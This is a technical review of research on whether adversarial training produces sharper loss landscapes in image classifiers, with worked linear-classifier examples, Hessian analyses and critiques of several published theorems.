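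Loss along a random direction, however, measures something different from the top eigenvalue. It reflects average curvature, and it is measured over much longer distances. Stutz and colleagues put the average length of a filter-normalised step in their own ResNet-18 at about 21. The longer distances probably explain why Yamada and colleagues saw differences along random directions while Liu and colleagues, who took small steps along random vectors, saw no change in robust error. The curves also don't control for the level of the loss, and on CIFAR-10 the networks trained at larger budgets fitted their training data much less well.

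The robust generalisation gap also grew with the budget. On CIFAR-10, the gap in accuracy between training and test images rose from 5.1 percentage points at a budget of zero to 12.8 at 8/255 and 22.0 at 16/255. On SVHN it rose from 3.9 to 19.1 and 31.3. Yamada and colleagues conclude that one should reduce sharpness to reduce the gap. But sharpness and the gap both varied with the budget, and a larger budget could widen the gap for other reasons, such as by making the test itself harder.

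Stutz and colleagues (2021) made a more tightly controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, though over a tiny range of budgets. They trained one ResNet-18 at 8/255 and another at 9/255, then measured how much the robust loss at 8/255 rose when they shifted each network's weights. The larger budget's solution looks slightly sharper on the average-case measure (1.33 versus 1.21) but flatter on the worst-case measure (5.84 versus 6.48).

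Both differences are too small to mean much. The first is smaller than the change from rescaling the baseline's weights, and the second is less than half the change from retraining the baseline. An increase of 1/255 is probably too small to test the claim with single networks.

### Paths between separately trained solutions

Researchers had found that in ordinary training, a curved path of low loss usually connects two solutions reached from different random starting points. Liu and colleagues tested whether this also holds for adversarial training. They joined two trained networks, with weights θ₀ and θₙ, by a Bézier curve:

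$$\mathcal B(t)=(1-t)^n\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\binom{n}{i}(1-t)^{n-i}t^i\,\hat\theta_i+t^n\theta_n,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The intermediate weights θ̂ᵢ determine how the path bends. The MNIST experiments used *n* = 2, which gives one intermediate point and puts the halfway point of the path at ¼θ₀ + ½θ̂₁ + ¼θ₂. For CIFAR-10, *n* was 4, with three intermediate points. These points were trained to minimise the average robust loss along the path, and training loss and test error were then recorded from one end to the other.

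For ordinary training and small adversarial budgets, researchers easily found paths between solutions along which the loss stayed nearly flat. At larger budgets, the paths they found crossed regions of higher loss. They concluded that solutions are less well connected under adversarial training, which would make it harder for an optimiser to move from a poor solution to a better one.

Failing to find a flat path between two solutions does not prove that they are separate, because a curve with more intermediate points might have succeeded. The search also has to minimise the robust loss, and Liu and colleagues' results indicate that this becomes harder as the budget grows, so the search may have worked less well at larger budgets. Even if the solutions are separate, they need not be sharp, because a path can leave a solution along its flattest directions, whereas sharpness measures the steepest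 one.

### Adversarial training against ordinary training

In both Liu and colleagues' and Yamada and colleagues' studies, the flattest networks were those trained with a budget of zero, which is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues computed their eigenvalues with the adversarial images held fixed. If PGD comes close to the worst case, this can only understate the difference from ordinary training, so in this respect their comparison with ordinary training is more secure than their comparison between positive budgets. But the level of the loss is a bigger problem when comparing with ordinary training, because ordinary training fits its data so closely.

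Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave the earliest report of sharper solutions in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*. They had expected adversarial training to flatten the loss. They first trained a ResNet-32 normally on CIFAR-10, then created one adversarial version of each training image and trained the network for another 200 epochs on the original and altered images together. They did this with each of three attacks: a single gradient step (FGSM) with a radius of 8/255, PGD with a reported radius of 1/255, and a spatial attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values.

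In filter-normalised plots, the network trained on FGSM images had the sharpest landscape, followed by the PGD network, the spatial-attack network and the ordinary network. Among the three attacks, this order matches how much each one changed the images. The average difference on a structural similarity index was 0.049 for FGSM, 0.008 for PGD and 0.003 for the spatial attack. The attacks also alter images in different ways, so the order may not be due to budget alone.

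The plots are weak evidence about adversarial training as the min-max problem defines it. Prabhu and colleagues judged sharpness by eye, and their description suggests that they created the adversarial images once and reused them, instead of attacking the network again as its weights changed. They also warn that starting from a trained network may have produced sharper solutions than adversarial training from scratch would.

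Yao and colleagues reported the opposite in 2018. They also began with ordinary training, for 100 epochs, but added only a short phase of adversarial training. For a LeNet on MNIST, this phase lasted five epochs, with a budget of 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm or 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it lasted ten epochs, with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) in the ℓ∞ norm or 1.2 in the ℓ2 norm. They tried five attacks, four of which took a single step.

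The top 20 eigenvalues of the Hessian were noticeably smaller after the adversarial phase on both datasets. Yao and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line from the original weights to the adversarially trained ones, and in every case it curved less at the adversarially trained end. They concluded that the min-max objective favours areas of low curvature, and suggested that robust training could be a systematic way to avoid sharp minima.

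These were most likely measurements of the clean loss. For the MNIST Hessians that used a single image, the paper specifies that the image came from the clean training data. It describes the larger Hessians as covering the training dataset or a random subset of it. If these measurements did use the clean loss, Yao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues took derivatives of different functions.

The learning rate may explain part of the flattening. On MNIST, Yao and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01 and halved it every five epochs, so it was about 0.00000002 by the end of ordinary training. They then reset it to 0.01 for the adversarial phase. Larger steps tend to move networks out of sharp regions, so five more epochs on clean images at that rate might also have lowered the eigenvalues. A control network trained this way would show how much of the change came from the adversarial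 images. However, Yao and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalue during robust training at several batch sizes and again found it smaller than in ordinary training, so the reset is probably not the whole explanation.

It is also unclear how robust their networks were. After training with a ten-step attack, the CIFAR-10 network classified 63.9% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 4.5% for the original network. But Yao and colleagues computed those attacks against the original network, and attacks computed against the retrained network would probably have succeeded more often.

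| Study | Model and data | Budgets (ℓ∞ unless stated) | Loss | Measure | Adversarial compared with ordinary training | Larger compared with smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2018 | LeNet on MNIST; small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 0, 0.1, ℓ2 2.8; CIFAR-10: 0, 0.02, ℓ2 1.2 | Probably clean | Top 20 eigenvalues | Flatter | Not tested |
| Prabhu and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 | 0; FGSM 8/255; PGD 1/255; spatial attack | Not specified | Filter-normalised plots | Sharper | Different attacks, so no clean comparison |
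| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Half-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10; LeNet on MNIST | CIFAR-10: 0, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255; MNIST: 0 to 0.4 | Robust, at each network's own budget | Top 20 eigenvalues | Sharper | Sharper |
| Yamada and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0, 4/255, 8/255, 12/255, 16/255 | Robust, presumably at each network's own budget | Filter-normalised curves | Sharper | Sharper |
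| Stutz and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 9/255 | Robust, at 8/255 for both | Average-case and worst-case flatness | Not tested | No clear difference |

### Sharper weights or a sharper loss?

When researchers measure each network at the budget it was trained with, a larger budget changes both the weights and the loss function whose curvature they measure. The curvature can therefore rise even if the weights stay the same, as it does in a one-weight model with loss ½(*wx* − *y*)² when an attack enlarges the input.

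Stutz and colleagues' measurements indicate how large this effect can be in a real network. In their ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, worst-case flatness at the same weights was 0.86 for the clean loss and 6.48 for the robust loss.

The 2018 and 2020 results can therefore both be correct. Adversarial training may lead to weights where the clean loss is flatter than after ordinary training. The robust loss at those weights may still be sharper than the clean loss after ordinary training.

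Testing whether a larger budget moves the weights to a sharper region requires measuring all the solutions with the same loss. Stutz and colleagues did this with the robust loss at 8/255, and Yao and colleagues probably did it with the clean loss. Neither comparison found clearly sharper solutions, but one covered a budget increase of only 1/255 and the other only a few epochs of adversarial training. The 2020 claim is better supported when sharpness is measured on each network's own training loss. This sharpness matters for optimisation because the training algorithm has to descend that loss, but it does not show that larger budgets select weights that are sharper when the loss is held fixed.

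## Why can a larger budget sharpen the loss of a linear classifier?

For a linear classifier, the worst input within the budget has an exact formula, so one can calculate the sharpness of the robust loss instead of estimating it. If the weights stay fixed and the example is still classified correctly under attack, a larger budget adds curvature in two ways and removes it in a third. The net effect depends on the data and on which Hessian one uses. Comparing trained solutions is harder because the robust loss has no minimum on many datasets.

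### Fewer weights withstand a larger budget

A binary linear classifier computes the score *w*·*x* and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Liu and colleagues define the version space as the set of weights that classify every allowed version of an input correctly. They show that, for classifiers with three or more classes, a larger budget shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged, because the larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

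For example, suppose there is a single input of length 1 and an ℓ2 budget of ε. The strongest attack pushes the input straight towards the decision boundary, whose distance from the input is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *yx*. The prediction therefore stays correct only if that cosine is at least ε. The weights can point up to 90° away from *yx* at a budget of 0, 60° at 0.5, and about 26° at 0.9. In three dimensions, the share of weight directions that meet this condition falls from 50% to 25% and then to 5%.

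With many training inputs, the weights must satisfy all of these limits at once. The largest budget at which some weight direction can do this is the maximum margin γ, the greatest possible distance between the nearest training input and a linear boundary through the origin that classifies every training input correctly.

A larger ε leaves the weights less room to turn before the classifier makes a mistake under attack, but the solution need not be sharper, because the distance to the nearest weights that fail also depends on the length of the weight vector. If *w* points exactly along *yx*, this distance is ‖*w*‖√(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.5, it is 0.87 for weights of length 1 and 8.7 for weights of length 10. The version space also doesn't determine sharpness because it describes robust error, and sharpness is a property of the loss.

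Training fails altogether when the budget is large enough. Liu and colleagues prove that zero weights, which ignore the input, are then optimal. If the budget is at least the length of the input, the attacker can move the input to zero, where every linear classifier gives all *K* classes the same score and has a loss of log *K*. Zero weights always have that loss, so no other weights can have a lower loss under attack.

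### Two sources of curvature

The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−*y w*·*x*)). The attacker raises it by lowering *y w*·*x*, and the most effective change of length ε points directly against the weights, which lowers *y w*·*x* by ε‖*w*‖. Writing ŵ for the unit vector *w*/‖*w*‖, the robust margin *m*, the adversarial input *x*′ and the robust loss are

$$m=y\,w^{\top}x-\varepsilon\|w\|,\qquad x'=x-y\,\varepsilon\,\hat w,\qquad \ell_\varepsilon=\log\!\big(1+e^{-m}\big).$$

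With σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), the gradient is −σ(−*m*)*y x*′. Differentiating again gives the full Hessian:

$$H_{\text{full}}=\underbrace{\sigma'(m)\,x'x'^{\top}}_{\text{data term}}+\underbrace{\sigma(-m)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|}\big(I-\hat w\hat w^{\top}\big)}_{\text{norm term}}.$$

The data term is the fixed-example Hessian. The norm term comes from the curvature of ‖*w*‖ and reflects how the attack responds to the weights. When *w* changes direction, the worst-case input moves along the surface of the ℓ2 ball, and it moves further if the budget is large or ‖*w*‖ is small. When *w* only gets longer, the worst-case input stays where it is, so the norm term adds no curvature in that direction.

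Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, derive a bound with the same structure. They consider weights whose length is at least θ_min, and show that the gradient of the robust loss changes by at most

$$C_{\theta\theta}+\frac{\varepsilon\,C_{\theta x}}{\theta_{\min}}$$

per unit of change in the weights. Here *C*_θθ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights when the input is fixed, and *C*_θx limits how fast it changes with the input. The bound grows with the budget, but an upper bound can grow while the curvature itself falls.

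If the budget grows while the weights stay the same and the example remains correctly classified under attack, the robust margin falls. This raises σ′(*m*) in the Hessian formula, because σ′ peaks at a margin of zero. The norm term also grows, because both σ(−*m*) and ε/‖*w*‖ rise. But the adversarial input becomes shorter, because the attack shrinks the part of *x* along *w*, which vanishes at a margin of zero, and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged.

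### The same weights at two budgets

With weights *w* = (1, 0), input *x* = (1, 0.5), label +1 and no attack, the margin is 1, σ′(1) is 0.197 and the squared length of the input is 1.25, so the top eigenvalue is 0.246. A budget of 0.5 moves the input to (0.5, 0.5) and cuts the margin to 0.5. The factor σ′ rises to 0.235, but the squared length of the input drops to 0.5, so the fixed-example eigenvalue falls to 0.118. The norm term adds 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.189 to the curvature in the second weight, which brings the full top eigenvalue to 0.264.

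The robust loss has become sharper at these weights, but the standard measurement, which holds the adversarial input fixed, shows it becoming less than half as sharp. This reversal depends on the input, as the following top eigenvalues for the same weights show. The last column treats ‖*w*‖ as a constant, a simplification that Liu and colleagues make.

| Input | No attack | ε = 0.5, fixed-example | ε = 0.5, full | ε = 0.5, norm treated as constant |
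|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.189 | 0.235 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.246 | 0.118 | 0.264 | 0.294 |
| (1, 2) | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.178 | 1.175 |

For the input (1, 2), the fixed-example value rises slightly, because the input's larger component is perpendicular to the weights and the attack doesn't change it. For (1, 0), even the full sharpness falls slightly. So a larger budget does not always sharpen the robust loss at given weights, even for a single correctly classified example.

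Liu and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion in an appendix. Their Theorem 3 concerns data that a linear classifier can separate at the larger of two budgets, and it claims that the curvature in every direction is at least as high at the larger budget as at the smaller one. They argue that the length of *w* does not affect the predictions, so one can set it to 1. The robust loss then becomes log(1 + e^(−*y w*·*x* + ε)), and its second derivative is

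$$\sigma'\big(y\,w^{\top}x-\varepsilon\big)\,x\,x^{\top}.$$

This expression can only grow with the budget if the weights classify the example correctly under attack. But unlike the true Hessian, it uses the clean input instead of the adversarial one and has no norm term. Liu and colleagues fix the length of the weights, then differentiate in directions that change that length.

The theorem fails for the actual robust loss. In all three examples, the curvature along *w* falls from 0.197 to 0.059 when the budget rises to 0.5. For the input (1, 0), the top eigenvalue also falls, although the theorem's formula gives a rise from 0.197 to 0.235.

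The claim can be repaired by keeping the weights at length 1 throughout, so that they can turn but not grow. If the weights turn from ŵ towards a perpendicular unit vector *t*, the second derivative of the robust loss along that path is

$$\sigma'(m)\,(t^{\top}x)^2+\sigma(-m)\,y\,\hat w^{\top}x.$$

Only the factors σ′(*m*) and σ(−*m*) in this curvature depend on the budget, and both rise as a larger budget lowers the margin towards zero. For the input (1, 0), the curvature grows from 0.269 without an attack to 0.378 at a budget of 0.5. So for an ℓ2 budget, the theorem's conclusion does hold among weights of a fixed length.

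It also matters that examples stay correctly classified, because σ′(*m*) falls as the budget grows once the margin is negative. Liu and colleagues expect their result to hold in practice if the overwhelming majority of examples are correctly classified under attack. At a budget of 16/255, Yamada and colleagues' ResNet-18 misclassified more than half of its attacked CIFAR-10 training images. A network is not a linear classifier, but any argument that requires examples to stay correctly classified is hard to extend to such budgets.

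### Under an ℓ∞ budget, the curvature moves into kinks

Most deep networks in this literature were trained with ℓ∞ budgets, which change the formula. The attacker shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, so the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum has no curvature except where a weight crosses zero. Kanai and colleagues show that the worst input stays at the same corner of the ℓ∞ box until some weight changes sign. Until then, the norm adds no curvature to offset the reduction from a shorter input.

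For example, let *w* = (0.6, 0.4) and *x* = (1, 0.5), again with the label +1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 moves the input to (0.5, 0), and the top eigenvalue falls from 0.267 to 0.061. Liu and colleagues' formula, which holds the input fixed, would give a rise to 0.306.

However, a larger budget makes the loss rougher where a weight crosses zero, because the slope of the robust loss with respect to that weight jumps there by 2εσ(−*m*). At *w* = (1, 0), with the same input and budget, the slope in the second weight is −0.378 just below zero and 0 just above it. Kanai and colleagues conclude that the ℓ∞ constraint can cause more non-smoothness than the ℓ2 constraint. Between sign changes, though, their ℓ∞ bound is *C*_θθ, with no term that grows with the budget.

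### Comparing solutions, not just losses

Even a correct version of Liu and colleagues' theorem would only compare two losses at the same weights. Yamada and colleagues point this out and set out to compare the solutions that training reaches at different budgets. For ℓ2 budgets, their Theorem 1 concludes that the solution is sharper when the budget is larger. Their Hessian keeps the norm term, and at the solution *w*\* its largest eigenvalue is

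$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{\varepsilon}{2\|w^{*}\|}.$$

Sharpness is proportional to the budget if the weights have about the same length at every budget, an assumption that Yamada and colleagues justify by filter normalisation.

To obtain this formula, they assume that the gradient is zero for every training example separately. At an ordinary minimum, only the average gradient has to be zero. The gradient for one example is −σ(−*m*)*y x*′, and σ(−*m*) is positive for any finite weights, so the gradient can only be zero if *x*′ = 0. The assumption therefore requires every adversarial input to be the zero vector.

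This means that every clean input has length ε, with positive examples at εŵ and negative ones at −εŵ. The classifier then has a robust margin of zero on every example, so under attack it gives each class a probability of one half and does no better than a classifier that ignores its input. The 2 in the formula comes from this probability. A dataset cannot meet the condition at two different budgets, because its inputs would need two different lengths. The theorem therefore can't compare solutions for the same data at different budgets.

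Part of the result holds without the assumption. The data term never has negative eigenvalues, so at any nonzero weights in two or more dimensions, the full sharpness is at least ε/‖*w*‖ times the average of σ(−*m*) over the examples. This lower bound rises with the budget if the weights keep their length and do not fit the attacked data better. But training at a larger budget can change both the length and the fit, and the bound does not apply to the fixed-example Hessian.

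Yamada and colleagues also tested their prediction on real data. They trained logistic regression to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 1 and ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 76.5/255. The top three eigenvalues rose almost linearly with the budget under both norms. They did not normalise the weights for this measurement, but checked that the weight norm did not change significantly.

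The ℓ2 result fits their formula, but the ℓ∞ result is harder to explain that way because the norm term is absent under ℓ∞ unless a weight is exactly zero. The loss may instead have become sharper because the adversarial inputs were longer. Most pixels in an image of a digit are black, and any change to a black pixel lengthens the input. The loss level may also have contributed, because robust training accuracy fell from 99.89% without an attack to 95.40% at the largest ℓ∞ budget.

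The sharper solutions in this experiment did not do worse on unseen data. At the largest ℓ∞ budget, robust accuracy was 1.24 percentage points higher on test images than on training images. Yamada and colleagues attribute this to early stopping based on robust test accuracy, and emphasise that the absolute difference between training and test robust accuracy grew.

### Random noise

Yamada and colleagues argue that adversarial noise sharpens the loss because it always points in the direction that raises the loss, and that not every disturbance of the inputs has this effect. Their Theorem 2 replaces the attack with uniform random noise of up to ε in each coordinate. Random noise does not depend on the weights, so the Hessian has only a data term. They find that its eigenvalues go to zero as the loss approaches its minimum. If training stops slightly short, the noise adds ε²/3 in every direction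 to the average of *xx*ᵀ, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with the loss.

The comparison between the two theorems is uneven. Both assume a zero gradient for each example, but in the first the adversarial inputs are zero and the loss is log 2, the same as for random guessing, while in the second the loss goes to zero. Much of the contrast is therefore between a classifier that has learned nothing and one that fits its data perfectly. Adversarial training can also drive the robust loss to zero if the budget is small enough, and then the curvature of that loss disappears too.

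Random noise should still matter less than adversarial changes. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An adversarial change of length ε lowers the margin by ε‖*w*‖, but a random change of the same length typically shifts it by only about ε‖*w*‖/28, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Random changes of length 1 also add only 1/784 to the average of *xx*ᵀ in each direction. When the loss is small, σ′(*m*) and σ(−*m*) are nearly equal, so the norm term from an attack of length 1 is larger than the contribution from these random changes unless ‖*w*‖ exceeds 784.

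Consistent with this, adversarial training gave much sharper curves than training with random noise of the same budget in filter-normalised plots of the MNIST classifiers. The random noise hardly changed the task, since training accuracy stayed at 99.89% at ℓ∞ budgets up to 16/255.

### When the loss has no minimum

If the budget is below the maximum margin γ, some weights classify every attacked training input correctly, with a positive robust margin. Multiplying those weights by 10 multiplies every robust margin by 10 and brings the loss closer to zero. No finite weights reach the lowest possible loss. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove this for the exponential loss e^(−*m*) and note that their analysis extends to the logistic loss. For the logistic loss, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training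 on Separable Data* (2019) shows that gradient-based training on adversarial examples lowers the robust loss at a rate of order ln(*t*)²/*t* after *t* iterations.

The curvature disappears along with the loss. Neither σ′(*m*) nor σ(−*m*) can exceed log(1 + e^(−*m*)), so if *R* is the length of the longest adversarial input,

$$\lambda_{\max}(H_{\text{full}})\ \le\ L_\varepsilon(w)\left(R^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|}\right).$$

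As training continues, the full sharpness tends to zero at every budget below γ. In the earlier example with the input (1, 0.5) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, lengthening the weights from (1, 0) to (10, 0) lowers the sharpness from 0.264 to 0.0035. Even without an attack, the shorter weights have about 70 times that sharpness, although both sets of weights make the same predictions.

Li and colleagues prove that when the ℓ2 budget is below γ, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin classifier, as it does in ordinary training. A suitably chosen budget makes this convergence much faster. A difference in sharpness between two such runs would therefore reflect the norm of the weights and how far training has progressed, rather than a different final decision boundary.

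Which of two solutions is sharper can depend on what is held equal in the comparison. This is true even for the single example *x* = (1, 0) with the label +1, where the best direction is (1, 0) at every ℓ2 budget below 1. The table gives the full top eigenvalue, with the fixed-example value in brackets.

| Held equal | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight length of 1 | 0.197 | 0.189 (0.059) | 0.428 (0.0025) |
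| Weight penalty of 0.05‖*w*‖² | 0.137 | 0.100 (0.054) | 0.900 (0.0025) |
| Training time of 100 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 (0.0100) | 0.079 (0.0024) |
| Robust loss of 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.012 (0.012) | 0.0015 (0.0005) |

The penalty row leaves out the penalty's own constant curvature. Training uses gradient descent with very small steps from a starting point near zero, and training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

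When classifiers are compared at equal weight length, penalty or training time, the full sharpness dips slightly at a budget of 0.5 and is much higher at 0.9. When they are compared at equal robust loss, it falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget requires longer weights, which make the loss flatter. Reaching a loss of 0.05 requires a weight length of about 3 without an attack, 6 at a budget of 0.5 and 30 at a budget of 0.9. The fixed-example sharpness falls with the budget in every row.

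When budgets are compared at equal training time, the difference in sharpness shrinks as training continues. At a training time of 100, the sharpness at a budget of 0.9 is about eight times that of ordinary training, and by 10,000 it is about twice. In the long run, both are close to one divided by the training time.

Above γ, a minimum exists. For the exponential loss, Li and colleagues show that the robust loss then has a single finite minimiser, and that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the weights. The example in the penalty row suggests how such a minimum could become sharp. Its norm term equals 0.1 × ε/(1 − ε), which grows without limit as the budget approaches the length of the input. The weights shrink towards zero at the same time, and near zero even a small change in them can reverse the attack's direction.

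## Why can a larger budget sharpen the loss of a deep network?

The worst input for a deep network has no exact formula, so the calculations for linear classifiers do not apply. A larger budget might still sharpen the robust loss for two main reasons. The worst input may jump as the weights change, which puts kinks in the loss. A larger budget may also leave more training examples poorly fitted, and the loss curves more on such examples. Only poor fit can directly raise the eigenvalues that researchers measure with the adversarial images held fixed, but its role in robust training is still a hypothesis. Neither explanation implies that sharpness rises at every budget, because training can collapse to a classifier that ignores its input.

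### When the worst input jumps

Liu and colleagues assume that the loss on a single example is smooth. As in Kanai and colleagues' bound, two constants limit how fast its gradient with respect to the weights can change: *L*_θθ as the weights move and *L*_θx as the input moves. Their Proposition 2 then limits how much the gradient of the robust loss can differ between two settings of the weights:

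$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(w_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(w_2)\|\ \le\ L_{\theta\theta}\,\|w_1-w_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

The proof first changes the weights from *w*₁ to *w*₂ while keeping the input at the worst case for *w*₁, which gives the first term. It then replaces that input with the worst case for *w*₂. Both inputs are within ε of the clean input, so they are at most 2ε apart, which gives the second term.

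The second term does not shrink as *w*₁ and *w*₂ approach each other. The robust loss is still continuous, but its gradient can jump where the worst input switches from one point to another. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. For ReLU networks, whose gradients can jump even without an attack, they add two constants to the bound and keep the ε term.

Such a jump occurs in their one-weight example with the loss log(1 + e^(θ*x*)) and the input *x* = 1. For any budget ε, the robust loss there is

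$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big).$$

Its slope is (1 − ε)/2 just left of θ = 0 and (1 + ε)/2 just right of it, a jump of ε. This jump equals the proposition's upper bound, because at θ = 0 the gradient changes by ½ per unit of input and the two worst inputs are 2ε apart.

At a budget of 0.6 the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so gradient descent passes through the kink and the loss keeps falling as θ becomes more negative. At a budget of 1 the loss is flat to the left of zero. Above 1 the left slope is negative and the kink becomes the minimum. At a budget of 1.2 the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 cannot settle at the kink because the slope's magnitude never falls below 0.1. From θ = 0.01 it jumps to about −0.10, then needs about ten small steps to return to zero.

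However, Proposition 2 gives only an upper limit, so a larger budget allows larger jumps in the gradient but does not guarantee them. For a linear classifier with an ℓ2 budget, the worst input moves smoothly as the weights change, except when all the weights are zero.

### What kinks can and cannot explain

Liu and colleagues propose the top Hessian eigenvalues as a local estimate of gradient scattering, but neither the full nor the fixed-example Hessian captures the jumps that Proposition 2 describes. Kinks therefore cannot directly explain the rise in eigenvalues that Liu and colleagues measured, though kinks could affect which parameters training reaches.

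Kinks can make the loss look sharper when researchers shift the weights a finite distance and rerun the attack, as Yamada and colleagues did. Each training image has its own kinks, at different weights. When a new input becomes the worst one, its loss must be rising faster along the path than the loss on the input it replaces, so the slope always jumps upwards. The kinks from different images therefore add up, and over a long enough shift they act like extra curvature, even if the Hessian at the starting point is small.

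Liu and colleagues tested whether the attack changes in this way. They moved the weights of their CIFAR-10 networks by a distance *a* in opposite directions along a unit vector, attacked the training images at both points, and computed the average cosine similarity between the two changes to each image. They tried distances from 0 to 1 and repeated each experiment four times to account for PGD's random start. The two attacks stayed very similar along random directions but were much less similar along the top eigenvector. Their MNIST networks showed the same pattern.

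This is good evidence that the attack depends on the weights most strongly where the loss is sharpest. It is weaker evidence that the worst input switches abruptly, because one that moved smoothly but quickly would give the same result. Sharpness could also cause the attack to change, rather than the reverse, since a step along the top eigenvector changes the network's behaviour more than a random step does, and attacks on two very different networks will differ.

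### Does the gradient fail to vanish?

Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues concerns stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. If training lasts *T* steps with a step size of 1/(*L*_θθ√*T*), then for large *T* and any γ ≥ 2 the theorem gives

$$P\big(\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(w_t)\|>\gamma\varepsilon L_{\theta x}\big)<\frac{4}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}.$$

The constant does not seem to follow from the proof. The proof shows that the average of ½*g*² − 2*g* is at most zero in the limit, where *g* is the gradient's length divided by ε*L*_θx. This expression is never below −2, and is at least ½γ² − 2γ whenever *g* exceeds γ. If *P* is the probability of exceeding γ, then

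$$0\ \ge\ -2(1-P)+\big(\tfrac12\gamma^2-2\gamma\big)P,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P\ \le\ \frac{4}{(\gamma-2)^2}.$$

The corrected bound is below 1 only if γ is greater than 4. At γ = 6 it is 0.25, compared with 0.14 in the theorem. The intermediate result does not imply the printed constant, because it allows every gradient to have *g* = 4, whereas the theorem allows only about 35% of them to exceed 3.9. Liu and colleagues give the same constant in the published conference version.

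The proof also assumes that the average length of the small-batch gradient equals the length of the full gradient, but noise can make the average longer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the limit on the average of ½‖∇*L*_ε‖² − 2ε*L*_θx‖∇*L*_ε‖ becomes 2ε*L*_θxσ instead of zero, which weakens the bound further.

Even with these repairs, the theorem puts an upper limit on how often gradients are large, so it cannot show that they stay away from zero. Liu and colleagues conclude from it that gradients do not vanish and that large ones become more likely as the budget grows, but the theorem shows only that the upper limit grows. In the one-weight example at a budget of 1.2, the corrected bound is informative only for slopes above 2.4, and the slope never exceeds 2.2. The bouncing between the two sides of the kink supports the idea better, though it comes from a single constructed case.

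In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gradients were larger with larger budgets late in training on CIFAR-10, and over the last 500 updates for LeNet networks on MNIST. They measured both sets of gradients on small batches of examples.

Kinks could cause this, but so could poorly fitted examples. If a network fits every example, the gradient on every small batch is close to zero. If many examples are still poorly fitted, their gradients may cancel over the whole training set but usually not within one batch. The norm of the full gradient would distinguish these two causes better.

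### Examples left unfitted

A network turns an input into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits *z*_c into probabilities *p*_c. For a fixed input, the chain rule splits the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss into two parts, given here as in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026):

$$\nabla_w^2\ell=\underbrace{J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J}_{\text{Gauss-Newton term}}+\underbrace{\sum_c (p_c-y_c)\,\nabla_w^2 z_c}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

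*J* contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and *y*_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Gauss-Newton term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits, and the remainder comes from the curvature of the logits as functions of the weights.

With two classes, let *s* be the correct class's score minus the other's, and *p* the probability of the correct class. The Hessian is then

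$$\nabla_w^2\ell=p(1-p)\,\nabla s\,\nabla s^{\top}-(1-p)\,\nabla_w^2 s.$$

The same form holds exactly for more classes if *s* compares the correct logit with the log of the summed exponentials of all the others. Both factors depend only on how confident the network is in the correct answer:

| Probability of correct class | Loss | Gauss-Newton factor *p*(1 − *p*) | Remainder factor 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
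| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

If ordinary training brings the probability of the correct label to 0.99 and training with a large budget holds it at 0.7 on attacked examples, the Gauss-Newton factor is 21 times larger in the second case. The level of the loss, which was a confounder when comparing the weights chosen at different budgets, is here the proposed cause of the sharper loss.

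Work on ordinary training supports several parts of this argument. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) proves that bounds on both parts of the Hessian shrink in proportion to 1 − *p* if the derivatives of the logits stay bounded. The curvature therefore disappears as the network fits every example, but it may not if some examples stay unfitted. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that curvature should also disappear in networks whose weights keep growing, because the loss shrinks exponentially while the derivatives grow only polynomially.

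The Gauss-Newton term also seems to matter most for sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), the term's top eigenvalue closely matched that of the full Hessian for a network trained on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Late in training, the network's margins rose and its sharpness fell. *DOME* (2025) cites several earlier studies that connect the largest Hessian eigenvalues with the Gauss-Newton term.

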